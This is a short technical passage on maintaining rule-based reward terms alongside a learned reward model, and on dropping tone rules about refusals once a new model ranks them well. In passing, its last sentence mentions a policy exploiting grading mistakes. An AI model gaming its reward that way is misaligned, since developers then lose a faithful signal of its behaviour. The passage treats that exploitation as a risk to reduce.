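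A rule term can also become unnecessary. Each time the developer replaces the base reward model, it's worth measuring the ranking error on held-out responses with and without each group of rules. If the new model ranks polite refusals well above preachy ones without the rules about tone, the developer can remove those rules, which leaves the policy fewer grading mistakes to exploit.
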